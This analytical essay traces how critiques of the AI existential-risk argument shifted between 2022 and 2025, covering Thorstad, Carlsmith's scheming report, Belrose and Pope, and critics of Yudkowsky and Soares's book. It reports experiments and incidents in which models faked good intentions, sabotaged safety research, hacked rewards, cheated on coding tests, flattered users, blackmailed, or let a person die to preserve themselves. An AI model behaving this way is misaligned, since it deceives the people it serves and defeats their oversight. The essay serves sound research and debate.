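Like Bostrom's argument, theirs works only if trial and error fails before AI systems are able to take over. Jenner and Treutlein expected it to fail, but listed this as a point on which reasonable people might disagree. In the discussion below the reply, one of them accepted that they had not dealt well with the possibility that AI systems might gain more by working within human society than by seizing power. But he thought that if AI improved very quickly, there would be little hope of AI systems staying within human institutions indefinitely. So the growth premise still affected how worried he was, even though his argument did not require it.

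Grace and her two opponents disagreed about what "goal-directed" and "superhuman" should mean, but none of them treated an intelligence explosion as a required step. Since a critic and two defenders agreed on this within weeks, her outline probably didn't omit it just because of the version of the argument she had chosen. The omission fits the explanation that advocates had already changed the argument. New evidence played a smaller part, mainly through the generated faces. A change in who the critics were can't explain her case, because she had already doubted the growth premise in 2014. Her post can't show when the argument changed, though, because it cites conversations rather than dated texts. In the later interview with Hear This Idea, she pointed to a written version by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that she considered more careful than her own.

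## Thorstad, 2022 to 2024: the growth premise attacked again

In November 2022, a few weeks after Jenner and Treutlein replied to Grace, the philosopher David Thorstad published *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022), a long criticism of the idea of an intelligence explosion. He called the growth assumptions behind it implausible. Both sides of the earlier exchange had treated an intelligence explosion as optional to the AI risk argument. Thorstad was then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, where part of his job was to study longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a major moral priority. A revised version of the paper (Thorstad, 2024) appeared online in *Philosophical Studies* in May 2024.

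Earlier sceptics had mostly questioned whether "general intelligence" means anything, or denied that machines would reach the human level soon. Thorstad set both objections aside for the sake of argument. In a 2025 interview on the podcast Into AI Safety, *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, he expressed some sympathy for the first objection, which resembles Kelly's and Chollet's, but thought the philosopher David Chalmers had answered it. Anyone who dislikes the word "intelligence" can instead suppose that AI scores on a bundle of reasoning tests rise far beyond the human level at an accelerating rate, and it would not be very reassuring to show that this isn't "intelligence".

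### A demanding definition

Thorstad defines a singularity hypothesis as the claim that some quantity will grow at an accelerating rate and that this growth will lead to a fundamental break in human history. Here the quantity is the general intelligence of self-improving AI systems, and the break comes when they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Chalmers, for example, imagined a machine at least as far above the smartest human as that human is above a mouse.

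Exponential growth is often too slow for this. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2 percent a year, and twenty years even with a doubling every two years. Most advocates therefore had hyperbolic growth in mind, where each doubling takes less time than the last and the quantity approaches infinity at a definite date. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

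Growth like this also has to last. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model that fitted a hyperbola to past population growth predicted an infinite population in 2026. In the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites, population instead levels off at around 11 billion by 2100.

### Five reasons for doubt

Thorstad's first reason is that sustained hyperbolic growth is an extraordinary claim, so its advocates need extraordinary evidence. Showing that it is physically possible is not enough. This is a fair response to Bostrom's model, but it has less force against someone who expects a short burst of rapid progress, which is a much less unusual prediction.

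His second reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the fish near the surface are caught first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. The productivity of the research behind Moore's law fell eighteenfold from 1971 to 2014, so the law held only because research effort grew enormously. Thorstad grants that AI researchers would cope better than people with the growing stock of knowledge to learn, but thinks they would still run out of easy discoveries.

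The third reason is bottlenecks. If nine tenths of a process can go as fast as anyone likes but the last tenth can't speed up, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Thorstad thinks some parts of AI development will be hard to speed up, such as building chip factories or improving algorithms that are already near their best. One such part is enough to prevent growth towards infinity, though progress could still be very fast, as with the bottlenecks Chollet described.

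Thorstad's fourth reason is physical limits, which he again illustrates with Moore's law. Packing more transistors into a chip makes it harder to cool, new factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors were already only about ten times as wide as an atom. These are all limits on hardware, but Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* raises the possibility that better software alone could make AI dramatically more capable. Software must have limits too, but the limits on hardware don't indicate where those are.

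The last reason is that intelligence rises much more slowly than computing power. Thorstad cites a 2022 study by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially but performance only linearly. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown at the same rate, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, and Thorstad asks what that could mean.

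Thorstad invited advocates to name a plausible measure of intelligence that had grown exponentially. Chess may already provide one, because its rating scale is logarithmic. Every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a program whose rating rises steadily has exponentially growing odds of winning. As with Kelly's argument, whether the growth looks exponential depends on the scale. To support the growth premise, though, advocates need a measure of how well AI systems can design better ones, and chess ratings don't provide that on either scale.

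### His answers to Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers's 2010 defense of the singularity in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* relied on what he called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis has to hold almost exactly for a great many generations, because gains that keep shrinking can lead to a ceiling, as in Naam's revised example. If the first gain is 10 percent and each later one is a twentieth smaller than the last, intelligence levels off at about seven times its starting level.

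According to Thorstad, Chalmers supported the thesis with one observation, that small differences in design ability, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, seem to determine whether someone designs a computer or nothing important. Thorstad replied that one example from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, is no evidence about the later generations. He also objected that Chalmers had switched between intelligence and design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was but couldn't have designed a computer. It also isn't obvious that the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person was small. These objections leave the thesis with almost no support, though they don't show that it is false.

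Bostrom gave five reasons to expect low recalcitrance, meaning that AI would be easy to improve. Thorstad found three of them plausible but too weak to support an explosion: that engineers could quickly improve the first computer copy of a human brain, that an AI could absorb something like the whole Library of Congress, and that it could run on more hardware. The other two were that one clever software insight might be enough, and that an AI might reach a level of general reasoning at which it could take over its own improvement. Thorstad thought these restated the hope of an explosion without giving evidence for it.

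### What the Moore's law figure shows

Bostrom's model also assumes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, and he took his historical support for this from Moore's law. Suppose a roughly constant effort doubles a system's capacity every eighteen months. Going from 1 to 2 adds one unit, and going from 1,000 to 2,000 adds a thousand units for the same effort, so the effort per unit has fallen a thousandfold. Recalcitrance is then proportional to 1/*I*. Once the AI supplies the effort itself, in proportion to its intelligence, growth is hyperbolic:

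d*I*/d*t* ∝ *I* ÷ (1/*I*) = *I*²

Thorstad answered that Bostrom had misread history in two ways. Research effort had not been constant, since doubling hardware capacity took eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Intelligence also had not doubled along with hardware. He concluded that the recalcitrance of hardware had been *rising*.

The eighteenfold figure doesn't support that conclusion, because it measures effort per doubling, while Thorstad defines recalcitrance as effort per unit. With a doubling every two years, capacity grew about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014. The last doubling therefore took eighteen times as much effort as the first but added about three million times as much capacity, so the effort per unit fell by a factor of roughly 165,000. That makes recalcitrance proportional to about 1/*I*^0.8 instead of 1/*I*, and the growth rate proportional to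 *I*^1.8 instead of *I*². Growth would still be hyperbolic, as it is whenever the growth rate's exponent is above 1. If hardware capacity were the same as intelligence, correcting Bostrom's mistake about effort would barely change his result.

Thorstad's answer depends on his other point, that intelligence lags behind hardware. If intelligence rises by one step each time hardware doubles, then the effort per step did rise eighteenfold, and progress eventually slows if an AI's design effort grows only in proportion to its intelligence.

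But hardware can also run more copies of an AI. If a million times the hardware can run a million times as many AI researchers, and their work adds up, design effort grows with hardware even though no individual researcher is much smarter. On the same historical figures, each doubling of hardware would then take a little over half as long as the one before, so growth would again be explosive. This calculation leaves out the mines, power stations and factories that hardware also needs. Thorstad may well be right that no explosion would follow, but his argument about bottlenecks supports that conclusion much better than his reading of Moore's law does.

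### From "implausible" to "undersupported"

Thorstad writes in the working paper's abstract that the singularity hypothesis rests on "implausible growth assumptions". The institute's web page for the paper uses a stronger phrase, "scientifically implausible", but in the journal abstract he calls the assumptions "undersupported". That is a weaker claim, because it means only that nobody has given enough evidence for the assumptions, not that they are probably false.

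Thorstad softened his wording in other passages too, but changed his argument less. In 2022 he recommended "very low credence" in the hypothesis, and in 2024 he recommended "low credence". He still wrote in 2024 that it should be uncontroversial that the hypothesis is false, but added that others may disagree. He kept the same five reasons and added a footnote explaining that by an "extraordinary" claim he means an implausible one. He also replaced a remark that the case for the hypothesis was "surprisingly thin" with the claim that the balance of evidence is against it, which is if anything stronger.

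A more important change was in which risk arguments Thorstad addressed. In 2022 he presented denying the singularity as a way to block Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument at the start. By 2024 he was also discussing newer arguments that don't rely on a singularity, including one by Joe Carlsmith, and he commended the attempt to make the case without it. Thorstad thought these arguments faced three difficulties that the older one avoided. If AI improves slowly, rivals have time to compete with any one system and people have time to react. If AI has only ordinary powers, such as hacking, money and social influence, advocates have to show how it could permanently disempower humanity, when even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe. And if the danger is distant, today's safety research may be useless by the time it arrives.

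The last difficulty doesn't follow from doubts about an intelligence explosion, because Thorstad had granted that AI might approach human level, and steady progress could bring it there soon. The other two difficulties are harder to answer. To meet them, advocates need evidence about what AI systems could do to people who have time to respond.

### Why he chose older texts

In the interview with Into AI Safety, Thorstad said he had wanted to answer the arguments for existential risk since about 2021, but people kept sending him forum posts and chat messages, and he thought serious work should go through peer review. He considered only the singularity hypothesis developed enough to answer, because two philosophers he thought excellent, Chalmers in a 2010 article and Bostrom in a 2014 book, had defended it at length. He chose it even though he thought it was already "fading in popularity".

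This is unusually direct evidence that the text a critic chooses to answer can determine which weak point the critic names. Thorstad's profession also mattered, since an engineer would have had less reason to look for the fullest philosophical statement of the argument. New results in AI had little influence on his objection. His main figures came from economists and from studies of computing power, and he added a footnote on how neural networks improve with scale only after an anonymous referee pressed him to.

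Thorstad also thinks the singularity matters to people who say they no longer rely on it. If the risk of catastrophe were 20 percent in every century, humanity could expect to last about five centuries, and surviving this one would gain only a few more. People who claim that reducing the risk now is overwhelmingly important therefore tend to assume that the risk will soon fall to almost nothing. When he asks why, the most popular answer is that superintelligent AI will protect us. The singularity is therefore important to some arguments about the value of reducing the risk, but an AI could be dangerous without it.

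### Replies

Some replies concede part of his case. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* grants in its abstract that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but maintains that self-improvement could still change AI capabilities quickly enough to matter for safety. Toby Ord, a philosopher who has put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 10 percent, found that growth towards infinity at a finite date is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, because the time for each round of self-improvement must shrink rapidly towards zero. If every round takes at least a week, for example, at most 52 fit into a year. But he also found that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity at any date.

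*Rebooting the singularity*, by Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, distinguishes strong and weak versions of the singularity hypothesis. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety and much easier to defend. Thorstad told Into AI Safety that people who talk about a "weak" singularity are backing away from what advocates used to say. He said their version drops both the accelerating growth and the claim that AI will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He didn't mind anyone making the weaker claim, but called it an entirely different one that needs its own discussion. He is right about that, but the weaker claim can still be enough for the risk argument, and his objections to hyperbolic growth don't refute it.

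The other half of Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's paper defends strong growth with data and a mathematical model. By default, the model assumes that doubling effective computing power doubles the number of AI researchers. A commenter on their announcement objected that chatbots need exponentially more computing power for steady gains in accuracy, and that identical copies don't bring new ideas as new colleagues do. Kirk-Giannini answered that the copies would work on different tasks. He imagined duplicating a talented researcher called Ava, and argued that a company that kept hiring people would have to accept weaker candidates, while every copy of Ava would be as good as the original. The commenter accepted this for the first few copies, but thought a company staffed entirely by Avas would share all her blind spots.

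The same reader found a misprint in a figure the paper took from research on linear programming, a method for finding the best way to allocate resources. The figure estimates the returns to software research, and progress accelerates if those returns are above 1. With the misprint corrected, the 90 percent confidence interval runs from 0.82 to 2.42, so the data are compatible with progress accelerating or not.

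## Belrose and Pope, 2023 to 2024: what neural network training shows about goals

While Thorstad was attacking the growth premise, other critics had new evidence about goals. OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 in March 2023, and anyone could ask it about right and wrong. Shah and Grace had mostly asked what an ideal agent would do and how closely a real system would resemble one, but the dispute now turned to what training a neural network produces.

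### GPT-4 and the specification of values

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, argued that Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI should become more optimistic because of GPT-4. He thought they had described two difficulties. One was specifying human values, meaning producing a function that scores outcomes roughly as an ordinary person would. The other was making an AI care about getting a high score.

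Yudkowsky had illustrated the first difficulty with someone who wishes for their mother, who is in a burning building, to be further from its centre, and this comes true in a way that harms her. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI used the example of Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom. Mickey wants a full cauldron, but the broom keeps pouring until the room floods. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go.

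Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 usually does what people mean and gives reasonable answers to ethical questions. A developer could therefore ask a later version whether an outcome is good and use the answer as the scoring function. He distinguished an AI that gives such answers from one that merely understands human values, which might lie about them or stay silent. He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about people, or that MIRI had ever expected a superintelligence to misunderstand them.

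Yudkowsky replied that since 1996 he had never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He said the hard part was shaping what it prefers. He argued that the complexity of human values matters because all of it has to get into the AI's preferences, and a good predictive model doesn't put it there. Another commenter compared Barnett's proposal to dialling a random phone number and asking whoever answers what is good. A third replied that a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model's understanding could be part of the AI that makes the decision.

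Barnett seems right that the broom story is about a badly specified goal, and one of the MIRI people he quotes conceded that they had not expected such good language ability so early. But advocates could give up the first difficulty and keep their conclusion, because the second alone would be enough for a catastrophe. Whether GPT-4 weakens the second depends on what its good behaviour shows about its preferences. One commenter asked how anybody could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and has none of its own. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett granted that GPT-4's apparent ethics might be fake, but found it more plausible that good behaviour learned in training carries over to new situations, as other things it learns do.

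### Carlsmith's counting argument

In November 2023, *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith 2023) made the fullest case for taking fakery seriously. It examined whether an AI might perform well in training in order to gain power later. Carlsmith put the probability at about 25 percent for an AI that is somewhat better than human level, pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation, and was trained by standard methods on varied, long, real-world tasks.

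Much of his concern came from a counting argument, which infers that training will probably produce bad goals because more bad goals than good ones fit the training data. Suppose developers reward an AI for collecting gold coins. If the AI isn't scheming, its goal has to be something close to that, such as gold coins, gold things in general (if all the gold things in training are coins), or the reward itself. A schemer's goal could be paperclips, staples or happiness for all time, because any of those might give it a reason to collect coins now and wait for a chance to take power. So more possible schemers than non-schemers do well in training, and "other things equal, we should expect SGD to select a schemer." SGD (stochastic gradient descent) is the usual method of training a neural network. It adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, in many small steps that improve performance.

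Carlsmith called this the strict counting argument and did not fully accept it. He credited Garfinkel with a version of the aeroplane-window warning that uses car parts. He also gave a hypothetical example with 2¹⁰⁰ schemer goals for every non-schemer goal. If each step of training can halve the remaining possibilities, 100 steps are enough to overcome those odds, and a large training run may have more than a million steps.

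Carlsmith relied more on what he called the hazy counting argument. He reasoned that there seem to be many ways for an AI to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a good reason to think training avoids them. He admitted that this was "unprincipled and informal". He also saw reasons for comfort, since a schemer has to do extra reasoning, which might hurt its performance, and training might keep changing its goals even if it behaved well.

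Part of Carlsmith's discussion supports Barnett. One argument for scheming is that a schemer can have a simpler goal, which takes up less of the network. Carlsmith supposed that a model uses at most 1 percent of its capacity for 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes at most a millionth of that capacity. A schemer would need to understand honesty anyway, so it would save very little capacity by not valuing it.

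### The parallel with overfitting

In February 2024, Nora Belrose, a researcher at the non-profit EleutherAI, and Quintin Pope, a doctoral student in computer science, criticized Carlsmith's argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They argued that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks always overfit, meaning they fit their training examples but fail on new ones.

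A small example shows the parallel. Suppose a network has to label the numbers from 1 to 20 as low (up to 10) or high. It is trained on the correct labels for ten of them, including 10 and 11, and must then label the rest. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to label the other ten, and all of them fit the training examples perfectly. Only one gets every new number right, and only 56 get at least eight right. If training picked among the 1,024 at random, the network would do no better on average than a coin toss. But a network that fits a single dividing line to the examples will get all ten right.

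Belrose and Pope used an example from a 2022 paper, in which a network learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such problems, and the network trained on 992. The number of functions that fit those 992 answers has more than 430 million digits, and the share of those functions that get even half of the other problems right is too small for standard software to calculate. Yet networks trained this way learn to solve new problems.

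Belrose and Pope cited an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues to show that networks can represent functions that fit the training examples but fail on new ones, and that ordinary training avoids them. Goldstein's team deliberately trained networks to do badly on examples outside the training set. Those networks were nearly perfect on the training examples but scored below 53 percent on new ones, where guessing gives 50. Ordinary training reached 98.5 percent on new examples, although it passed close to many of the bad networks on the way. The counting argument also implies that larger networks should overfit more, because they can represent more functions, but larger networks usually do better on new examples.

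### What to count

Belrose and Pope blamed the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities are equally likely if nobody has a reason to favour any of them. The principle gives different answers depending on how someone divides up the possibilities. In one of the standard paradoxes they mention, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres. If every length is equally likely, half the cubes have sides of 1 centimetre or less. Those same cubes have volumes of 1 cubic centimetre or less, and the largest possible volume is 8. If every volume is equally likely instead, they make up only an eighth of the total.

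Belrose and Pope thought training was unlikely to give an AI a "goal slot", a separate part whose contents could change while the rest of the system stayed the same. Keeping a network ready to serve any possible goal, they argued, wastes capacity. They thought a network instead learns many habits suited to different situations, and people describe the resulting behaviour as having a goal. This was their reply to a possible defence of the counting argument. A defender might say that goals are the right things to count because they explain everything else an AI does, which Belrose and Pope said assumes that an AI has a goal slot.

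Belrose and Pope gave the example of a hospital system that generates surgical plans and picks the one that a program trained on past cases rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With more and more plans to choose from, the system would find ones that fool the program, such as cleaning the operating room constantly and never operating. That would make it useless, but it wouldn't start scheming, for example by blackmailing the hospital's managers.

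Belrose and Pope concluded that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously in future AI was perhaps 0.1 percent or less. Their objection to the counting argument can't support a number that low, because a bad argument for scheming is not evidence against it. They briefly offered some evidence against scheming but left the details to a later post. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, while a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically in response to a subtle sign that it could escape. Their number is hard to compare with Carlsmith's 25 percent, because his assumes an AI that already has coherent goals and understands its situation.

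### Replies

Carlsmith welcomed the essay in a comment but thought it had not refuted his hazy counting argument. He gave the example of Bob, who went to a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we don't know Bob's tastes, it seems reasonable to think he probably ate Chinese food. If we then learn that he played golf last week, although the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses, we still know little more about where he ate. Likewise, Carlsmith argued, counting could fail to predict overfitting and still be of some use for predicting scheming.

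Carlsmith argued that overfitting counts directly against scheming only if someone can name the property that training favours and show that schemers lack it. That property can't just be consistency between training examples and new ones, because a schemer pursues the same goal in both. He agreed that good evidence about what training favours would matter far more than any counting argument. He also noted that Belrose and Pope had not discussed his report's two arguments about the path training takes. In one, an AI picks up a long-term goal for some ordinary reason and starts scheming once it understands that it is in training.

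Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, objected in a comment that Belrose and Pope had counted functions when they should have counted the networks that implement them. Suppose that 30 binary digits fully describe a network. If the rule "low up to 10" fixes 10 of them, the other 20 can take any value, so 2²⁰ networks follow that rule. A rule with ten arbitrary labels might fix 20 digits, which leaves 2¹⁰ networks. The simple rule then has 1,024 times as many networks, so counting networks instead of functions predicts that training will find the simple rule.

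On this way of counting, good performance on new examples is no evidence against scheming, because a scheming AI with almost any goal would get those right too. Byrnes accepted that counting shows very little if scheming is beyond an AI's abilities. His correction keeps the parallel from refuting counting in general, but it doesn't show that schemers are more numerous. Showing that would require estimating how many settings of a real network's weights produce a schemer, which nobody knows how to do.

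Another reader pointed out that engineers had to work hard to find training methods that avoid overfitting. Overfitting is rare today, but that doesn't mean people were wrong to expect it, and nobody has yet done the equivalent work on scheming. The benefits of larger networks are some evidence against this argument, since people had expected size to make overfitting worse. But overfitting was also much easier to work on, because engineers could detect it by testing the network on examples held back from training, and a competent schemer would pass that test.

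Commenters on Belrose and Pope's essay later discussed an experiment in which training produced the wrong goal. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program to play a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The program learned to go right rather than to get the coin. Putting the coin in random places in just a couple of percent of the training games was enough to rule out this goal, along with countless stranger ones that would also have fitted the data. But the researchers had to know which detail to vary, and they could see the program run past the coin.

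### Turner's memo

In March 2024 Alex Turner published a memo, inspired by a draft of Belrose and Pope's essay, that made a narrower claim than theirs. He thought the well-known counting arguments gave almost no evidence that a language model would become a schemer if its developers never trained it to pursue goals. He made no claim about systems deliberately trained to act as autonomous agents. Developers now train systems this way much more than they did in 2024. Turner remained worried about people instructing AI agents to carry out large projects, misuse by governments and the concentration of power.

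Turner also criticised Bostrom's 2014 book for dismissing reinforcement learning, the training method based on rewards. Bostrom had argued that this method typically creates a system that seeks to maximise reward. Turner replied that in modern methods the reward mainly controls how strongly training reinforces whatever the network just did, which doesn't imply that the network seeks reward. Turner added that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers determine the reward, had become one of the best tools for making models like GPT-4 behave well.

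This was a notable change of mind for Turner, who had proved theorems about what most reward functions favour. He now joked that he was something of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments because he had written two papers of them, and said he had misdirected thousands of hours. He had been working on the question for years, so a change in who the critics were can't explain his shift.

### A new target

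Belrose and Pope objected to the step from "many bad goals are possible" to "training will probably produce one". In the 2014 argument, that step is part of the fourth premise, that the system's goals are not ours. Belrose and Pope did not dispute an intelligence explosion or what a successful schemer would do with its power. Grace had left scheming as an exception to her optimism about learned values, and they challenged that exception.

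Carlsmith's report was only three months old when Belrose and Pope criticised it, but much of their evidence was older. Neural networks had been generalising well for years, and Garfinkel had objected to the same kind of inference in 2020. Before the report, critics had no long, careful statement of the counting argument to quote and criticise in detail, so its publication explains the timing of Belrose and Pope's objection better than new evidence does. New evidence better explains the timing of Barnett's argument, which nobody could have made before language models followed instructions well.

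### What experiments have found since

Later experiments tested directly what models learn beyond their training task. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no explanation. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as recommending that AI enslave humanity. On a selected set of questions, 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, and none of the original model's were. The newer GPT-4.1 reached about 50 percent, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

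When Betley and colleagues used the same insecure code but had the user ask for it, for example for teaching, the broad misbehaviour did not appear, so the content of the code doesn't seem to be the whole cause. It didn't appear with secure code either. The researchers suggested that the model is affected by the apparent intent behind the answers. A model with no assistant training also became misaligned, so the effect doesn't depend on any particular company's method of training assistants.

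This result gives little support to either side of the 2024 dispute. The models generalised in a recognisable way, from careless or malicious code to malicious advice, whereas strict counting would suggest goals scattered at random among all those that fit the 6,000 pieces of code. But nobody wanted the models to generalise this way, and Belrose and Pope had written that deep learning is strongly biased towards networks that generalise "the way humans want".

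The extra training in that experiment was deliberately bad, but researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that a similar effect can come from reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in its task. They taught a model about possible cheats, then trained it on coding tasks from the company's own training. The model learned to cheat. Without any training in deception, it also faked good intentions in 50 percent of test responses and sabotaged safety research in 12 percent of test cases. This is closer to scheming, though the researchers had told the model about the cheats. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable mostly stopped cheating from leading to the other misbehaviour, which fits the idea that apparent intent matters.

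Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried to reproduce Anthropic's result at the UK AI Security Institute without Anthropic's private training tasks. They reproduced the effect only partly. One reader of the paper noted that misalignment was rare on all but one of the tests and that the error bars were wide. The prompt that asked the model to cheat also produced the highest average rate of misalignment, which seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding.

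Belrose and Pope had proposed predicting an AI's goals from the behaviour visible in its training data. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed every sequence containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A second model trained on the remaining sequences could still become misaligned. The remaining numbers looked harmless, so reading the training data may not be enough to predict what a model learns from it.

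The second result concerns the "goal slot". The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes work by Soligo and colleagues, who found a single direction in a model's internal activity corresponding to the misbehaviour. Adding it to a normal model made up to 50 percent of the answers misaligned, and removing it from a misaligned model eliminated the misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a less complete success. Training on risky financial advice raised the misaligned share of a Llama model's answers from zero to 40.7 percent, and pushing the model's internal activity towards honesty lowered it only to between 20 and 25 percent.

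A single internal direction controls so much of the behaviour that the models look less like a loose collection of habits than Belrose and Pope expected. But the direction isn't a goal slot either, because the models don't seem to be pursuing anything in particular. Betley and colleagues call the behaviour diffuse and "non-goal-directed". Their models also said openly, when asked, that AI should enslave people, and a scheming model would have hidden that view.

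## Two critiques of the same book, 2025, and the incidents that followed

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argued that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Two critiques followed in late November, dated five days apart. The critics had read the same book and could draw on the same research, so comparing their critiques helps test whether the text being criticized determines which weak point critics identify.

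### The book's argument

On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares started from the point that AIs are "grown rather than crafted". Developers train a system until it performs well, but they don't write its motives themselves. The book's argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI companies will eventually build superintelligence.
2. They will grow it by training, so nobody will choose the motives it ends up with.
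3. Those motives will almost certainly be strange ones that conflict with what people want.
4. A superintelligence with such motives would defeat humanity, and everyone would die as a side effect.
5. Engineers can't fix this by trial and error, because the first AI able to win leaves them no second try.

Other reconstructions of the argument are shorter than this one. *IABIED Book Review* has three premises: intelligence is powerful enough to change or destroy the world, people will probably build superintelligence this century, and aligning it is extremely difficult.

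Much of the argument depends on the third premise. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that the AI would pursue something that looks pointless to us, even if its developers asked for nothing evil or foolish and it didn't resent its instructions. Three chapters of the book tell the story of a fictional AI called Sable to show how humanity might lose.

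An intelligence explosion is not on the list. When the authors explain why there is only one try, they imagine an AI that escapes and improves itself, but they mention self-improvement alongside inventing new biotechnology and add "or whatever else it would do". Refuting the explosion would remove one way for an AI to become unbeatable, but the rest of the argument would remain.

### Human faults or alien ones

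*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* is the first critique, by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025). The three run Mechanize, an AI company, so they have a financial interest in the book being wrong. They open by saying that their critics think their work will destroy the world. Matthew Barnett had argued in 2023 that GPT-4 should make Yudkowsky and his colleagues more optimistic. The three chose the book because they thought there was no standard argument for AI doom and the book came closest to one.

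Their main complaint is that the book makes a claim about current training methods with almost no evidence from current AI. They counted about 800 words of dialogue between two fictional aliens in the chapter on motives, and over 1,400 words about a fictional AI company, but found effectively no experiments.

In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, part of the online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares list more real incidents that they think match their theory of "alien drives". Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in a test. In an invented scenario, several models let a person die to preserve themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks, xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and ChatGPT flattered its users after an update. Chatbots also drew some users into delusions.

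Barnett and colleagues answered that every item on the list is recognisably human, since people blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was human. They added that such behaviour is rare, and that anyone willing to accept superintelligent humans, as Yudkowsky and Soares seem to be, should also accept AIs that are morally similar to humans.

S.K., who defended the book, replied passage by passage in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*. Among his counterexamples was GPT-4o, which developed a persona obsessed with spirals and asked users to post messages about it online. He also noted that nobody had tricked Grok into its outburst. Its developer had apparently told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and almost no human would respond to that instruction by playing Hitler. He thought that if AIs do have human drives, aligning them might be as hard as stopping Germans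 from supporting the Nazis would have been.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay called the question of alien preferences a red herring, because a single human who became superintelligent could also be a disaster. That seems right, since people who would never hurt a neighbour have done terrible things with unchecked power. But if an AI had human motives, they would be easier to predict than alien ones, which would count against the book's claim that a mature AI's preferences are practically impossible to foresee.

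### Evolution and upbringing

Yudkowsky and Soares support their third premise by comparing training with natural selection. Evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, but we ended up liking ice cream, which would have been hard to predict. In *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than…*, another part of the online supplement, they add that even wanting children is not quite caring about genetic fitness. Similarly, they expect an AI to acquire drives that earned high scores in training but lead to different outcomes once it has more power.

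Barnett and colleagues think the comparison between natural selection and gradient descent fails because natural selection can change only the genome, while gradient descent adjusts every connection in a neural network directly. The human genome's roughly three billion letters fit in less than a gigabyte, while a brain has something like 100 trillion connections, and most of what they store comes from experience. Evolution therefore has only coarse control over what a person ends up wanting. Barnett and colleagues compare evolution to someone who designs a training program and then lets that program train the network, which makes the result harder to predict.

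They think a child's upbringing is a better comparison. Someone who grows up where everyone considers lending at interest immoral will very probably come to think so too. S.K. replied that societies have taught for centuries that sex outside marriage is wrong, with much less success.

The objection to the evolution comparison is good, but it doesn't establish that developers get the motives they train for. Gradient descent can adjust every connection, but only in response to how the network behaves on the training examples. If two sets of motives lead to the same behaviour on all of them, the training signal is the same for both. For example, one game-playing program learned to run right instead of fetching the coin, even though its training had the same fine control over every connection. Without the comparison, Yudkowsky and Soares have less reason to call bad motives nearly certain, but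 bad motives remain possible.

### Whether there is only one try

Yudkowsky and Soares see the central difficulty as the gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but the ideas have to work after it.

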